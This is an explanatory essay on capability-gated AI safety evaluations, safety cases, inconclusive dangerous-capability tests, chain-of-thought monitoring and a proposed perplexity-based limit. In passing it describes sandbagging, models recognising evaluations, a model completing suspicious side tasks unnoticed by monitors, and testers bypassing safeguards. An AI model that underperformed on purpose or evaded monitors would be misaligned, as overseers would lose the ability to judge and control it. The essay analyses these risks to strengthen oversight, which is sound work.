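A protection or permission is capability-gated if it is justified only while an AI system cannot do some stated thing. For example, a company might release a model without special protections because the model couldn't guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If the model gained that ability, the company would lose its justification for omitting the protections. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens is not capability-gated, because it does the same job whether or not the model could answer them.

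Several large developers have made such conditions part of their policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these developers name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how often they succeed.

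Evaluation results go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that developers can make in one. In an inability argument, they claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, they claim that it could not do so because of measures such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the system could do great harm but claim that it wouldn't. In a deference argument, they rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

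*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause harm, because testing what a model can do was the best-established method. It also predicted that this reliance would end once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Control arguments are the obvious next step, but they also depend partly on what models cannot do, because monitoring works only while the model can't evade it.

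### From a failed test to a missing ability

A rule-out evaluation is a test whose failure by a model counts as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would pass the test.
3. This model failed the test.
4. So it lacks the ability and can't cause the harm.

The logic is valid, but the second step is often doubtful. A capable model can fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or unsuitable software. GPT-4.5 won half as many Turing-test games without its persona as with it, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and doing so takes no special skill.

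Developers try to make the second step more reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes testing several versions from different stages of training. Some had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that testers wouldn't mistake a refusal for an inability. Anthropic then based its decision on the scores from all the versions.

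As models improve, a failed test also gives less assurance that a dangerous ability is absent. Suppose testers think a model has a 20% chance of having such an ability, and that a model with the ability would pass their test 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5%. Now suppose the testers think a much stronger model has a 60% chance of having the ability. If it fails the same test, the chance is still 23%.

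Passing a rule-out test is harder to interpret than failing one. These tests are usually easier than causing the harm, since testers can't ask a model to make a real weapon. So a model that passes may not be dangerous, but the developer has lost its evidence that the model is safe.

### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, didn't need stronger protections against weapons-related misuse. Its policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASL) with increasingly strong protections, and a model may stay at a lower level only while tests show that it doesn't need the next one. Earlier models had stayed at ASL-2, but Claude Opus 4 did better than they had on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had seen. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3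 threshold, but wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

OpenAI soon reached the same position. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Forecasters had given this change of rating a 30% chance at the start of the year. In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, again because it could not rule out the capability.

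Anthropic could still rule out the need for ASL-4 in May 2025, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published that August, has a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". Within a year of that May, Anthropic could no longer easily rule it out for the risk that a model could automate AI research, which might let AI development run ahead of human control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had "roughly reached" the thresholds Anthropic had set for a straightforward rule-out by benchmark. The judgment had already been difficult for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, released six months after Opus 4. Both cards list the same suite of AI research tasks, including writing a compiler and training a small language model.

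*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with an experimental harness. The threshold was 100-fold, and the testers associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, according to the post.

| Date | Model | Ability in question | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping to make weapons | Added ASL-3 protections as a precaution |
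| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping to cause biological harm | Treated the ability as present |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattacks | Treated the ability as present |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating AI research | Relied on staff judgment and wrote a report on sabotage risk |

In the first three cases, the developer applied the protections when the tests became inconclusive. People then stay protected even when a test can no longer settle the question, because the developer must show that the model is safe without the protections. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead looked for other evidence that the model was still below the threshold, and found it in qualitative impressions and a staff survey.

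*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that the survey covered 16 people. It says that Anthropic based its conclusion about the model's ability, and therefore about the risk, mainly on their answers. The respondents used the model in their own work and may have noticed weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But they also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, and nobody knows how often a survey like this is accurate.

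Anthropic had recognised the problem and promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model was safe to release under ASL-3 but thought the system for deciding this had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse. He also wrote that the model had saturated Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

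A developer can compare a new model with an earlier one instead of using a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison is useful only for a model that trails another, and only if the company assessed the leading model properly.

By September, OpenAI no longer cited a lack of cyber capabilities as the reason for releasing its best model. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports that the company's assessment of GPT-6 Astra described a significant increase in those capabilities, alongside stronger safeguards and monitoring.

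### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Many safety tests measure how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives its user when it has something to gain. Such a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. If the model can recognise a test, good behaviour may show only that it can behave well when tested.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the model won't consider whether it is being tested.

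Like a text detector's catch rate, the 96% means little without the false positive rate, which here is how often the model suspects a test in real conversations. If that rate is 95%, the model can hardly tell tests from real conversations, so its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it is only 5%, testers have a serious problem. A model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it.

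Here the roles are reversed, with the tester imitating real use and the model trying to detect the imitation. The same mathematics applies, so longer tasks should make a test easier to recognise, just as a bot is easier to recognise from many posts than from one. An agent that works for hours sees many details, and the tester has to get all of them right.

At the end of 2025, there was limited evidence that models deliberately underperform on evaluations. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but that AISI had not seen them try it spontaneously. That finding is now a year old and predates several generations of models.

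Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or study records of real use. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic also repeated some behavioural tests while trying to suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated. With this method, the scenario doesn't have to fool the model, but the researchers must have found the right representations.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

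A person or another program can check the steps a reasoning model writes out for signs of cheating or deception. Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new but fragile opportunity. On a hard enough task, a model has to use this text as working memory, so a complicated plan has to appear in words that others can read.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works as a safeguard only if the model cannot do the dangerous task without writing down its reasoning, and cannot write innocent-looking reasoning while it pursues something else. Korbak and colleagues warned that both conditions could change. Further training might make the reasoning less readable, particularly if developers reward it for looking good, and new kinds of model might not reason in words at all.

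Some later results point in that direction. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, though not to a level Anthropic considered concerning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapted harness and its reasoning setting at "none". This suggests that strong models can manage quite complicated tasks without a long written train of thought, but it is only indirect evidence, because the games aren't dangerous and the model could still leave itself notes in its visible replies.

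The other checks depend partly on monitoring. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. A low score on a rule-out evaluation therefore becomes less convincing if the model's reasoning stops being readable, even if the test stays the same.

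AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, says safety increasingly depends on overseeing models before, during and after use. As models do longer tasks with less supervision, people have to trust this monitoring more.

### How these gates differ from a CAPTCHA

People attack a CAPTCHA to get what it protects. A rule-out evaluation comes under pressure even if nobody attacks it, because developers are already trying to make models better at useful work. A model that is good at biology or at finding bugs may also be better at helping with a pathogen or a cyberattack. In AI research, developers are deliberately building the ability that the evaluation tests for.

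People connected with the test may also want the model to fail. A spammer gains when a program passes a CAPTCHA, but an AI company can release its product sooner and with fewer restrictions if the model does badly on a dangerous task. Even if no company cheats, a tester who forgets to try a better harness makes an error that benefits the employer, and no customer will complain about it.

Website operators usually notice when a CAPTCHA fails, because spam or fake accounts appear. A model that has become able to help with a biological attack gives no comparable sign until someone uses it for one. The ability may even appear after testing, when users build a better harness for a released model.

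Discovering a failure late also does more harm with an AI model than with a CAPTCHA, because a site can delete ten thousand fake accounts but nobody can undo an epidemic. A CAPTCHA only has to work while the visitor is answering it, whereas permission to release a model covers everything people will do with it later. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

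AI developers have some advantages over website owners. They know which model they are testing, can test it before anyone else uses it, and can repeat a test thousands of times. They can also set the warning threshold well below the level of ability that would make a model dangerous. How much time this gives them depends on how fast models improve.

### How long a safety margin lasts

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure here. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, its time horizon is two hours. Most of the paper's tasks involve software.

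Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger protections once its time horizon reaches 100 hours, and its present model manages 25. The margin is fourfold. If the time horizon doubles every d months, a margin of m lasts

t = d × log₂(m)

months. A fourfold margin is two doublings.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, so the margin would have lasted 14 months. In November 2026, it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which shortens the margin to 7.2 months. If the developer needs three months to build and check a new evaluation, 4.2 months are left.

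A developer can also do the calculation in reverse to find how large the margin must be. It must last until the next scheduled test and then for the three months it takes to respond.

| Time between tests | Margin needed at a 7-month doubling | Margin needed at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 12 months | 4.4-fold | 18-fold |

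By this calculation, a company that tested once a year with a fivefold margin was safe at the old pace. At the new pace, it would need to either increase the margin to 18-fold or test about every five months.

The calculation assumes steady progress, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after an earlier METR update, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

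Progress can also come in jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. If progress is three times as fast as expected, a margin that should last 7.2 months lasts 2.4, which doesn't give the developer enough time to build the new evaluation.

Defining time horizons by 50% success, as METR does, can also overstate the safety margin. METR's 2025 paper found that models' time horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter than for 50%. METR's statistical model treats success as an S-shaped curve that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale of task length, so the horizon for 20% success should be about five times longer than for 50%. A model with a fourfold margin would therefore already complete about 23% of the tasks at the danger threshold. This may not matter if the harm requires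 reliable work, but if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, the margin is already gone.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, since a small gain in score might reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Time horizons do use a unit that people understand, but nobody has shown that going from 25 hours to 50 adds as much danger as going from 50 to 100, or that performance on software tasks is a good guide to performance in laboratory work.

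The three months for a new evaluation may also be too few. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones. Timing a person on a 100-hour task means paying an expert for two and a half working weeks, and one attempt isn't enough. Good tests therefore take longer to build, even as each one stays useful for less time. Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have often been far too low, which is another reason to treat 4.2 months as optimistic.

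### A proposed limit based on perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed making permission to proceed depend on a single measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most AI techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

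Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned this into a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

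Perplexity has no ceiling that models are about to reach, and it has tracked progress while one benchmark after another saturated. It may also be a better measure than the computing power used in training, which some laws rely on. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around.

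Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model's perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and barely changes perplexity.

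OpenAI's models illustrate the difficulty. The table gives each model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using figures that Faisal reports.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

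A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed the whole development of reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now than it would have then.

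Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. He examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the present pace.

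Ivanov's estimate comes from a period when nobody had a reason to avoid low perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies under a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods. Both would make the slowdown smaller than Ivanov's figures suggest.

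This would be an unusual case of Goodhart's law, because developers under a perplexity limit would want a good model to score badly. A bad score is easy to produce, whereas the good score developers usually want on a benchmark can be hard to get. Ivanov gives the example of a model that can't produce the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. An inspector would spot that trick at once, but might miss subtler ones. Companies also split text into different units and test on different data, so an outsider can't simply compare their perplexity figures.

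None of this has happened yet, because no company has agreed to a limit. For now, the case against perplexity is based on results from when nobody was trying to game it, and on a reasonable prediction of what companies would do under a limit. The two companies are also competitors, though Kaplan's argument relies largely on figures that OpenAI published against its own commercial interest.

Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the numbers. These measures are more closely tied to the danger, but companies could still benefit from a low capability score, and a test of whether a model can evade monitors is still a rule-out evaluation.

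### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give each permission an expiry date. A developer that calculated a margin of 7.2 months could let the permission lapse after four months unless someone repeats the tests and renews it. This sets a date for catching a failure that could otherwise go unnoticed. However, staff have to reassess models that may not have changed, and customers can't be sure that a product they rely on will remain available. Expiry dates also can't work for models that people have already downloaded.

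Early-warning thresholds make a developer act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Like a lower threshold in a text detector, they catch more real cases but also raise more false alarms. In a false alarm, a company restricts a harmless model, which may then refuse to answer a biology student's question. Anthropic measures how often its models refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, because protections can easily become too broad. A company with an early-warning threshold also loses money if a competitor with a higher threshold releases first, which is one of OpenAI's arguments for shared rules.

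Scheduled retests help detect abilities that appear after release, if testers use the best current harness rather than the one from launch day. Automated tests are easy to repeat. Trials with human volunteers can take weeks, but they are often the most informative tests for biological risks. A company might run the automated tests monthly and the human trials only when the automated scores change, but it would then be relying on the automated tests to detect every important change.

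The most durable remedy is a safeguard that still works when the model has the ability. When Anthropic repeated its biology prompts with the ASL-3 protections switched on, the protections blocked every harmful response. Determined attackers do better than a fixed set of prompts. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

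Such a safeguard, like a CAPTCHA, makes an attack harder but not impossible. It can also become less effective over time, since a more capable AI system may be better at finding ways past another system's filters. Developers therefore need to test the safeguard with the strongest attackers available, including AI systems. They also need to pay for the extra computing and accept that the safeguard will occasionally block a customer wrongly.

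Developers have to start on these safeguards while the models still fail the tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that arguments from control and trustworthiness lacked well-established methods and that nobody had tried them under real conditions. A company that waits until its last rule-out evaluation stops working will have to rely on those arguments for the first time with its most dangerous model.
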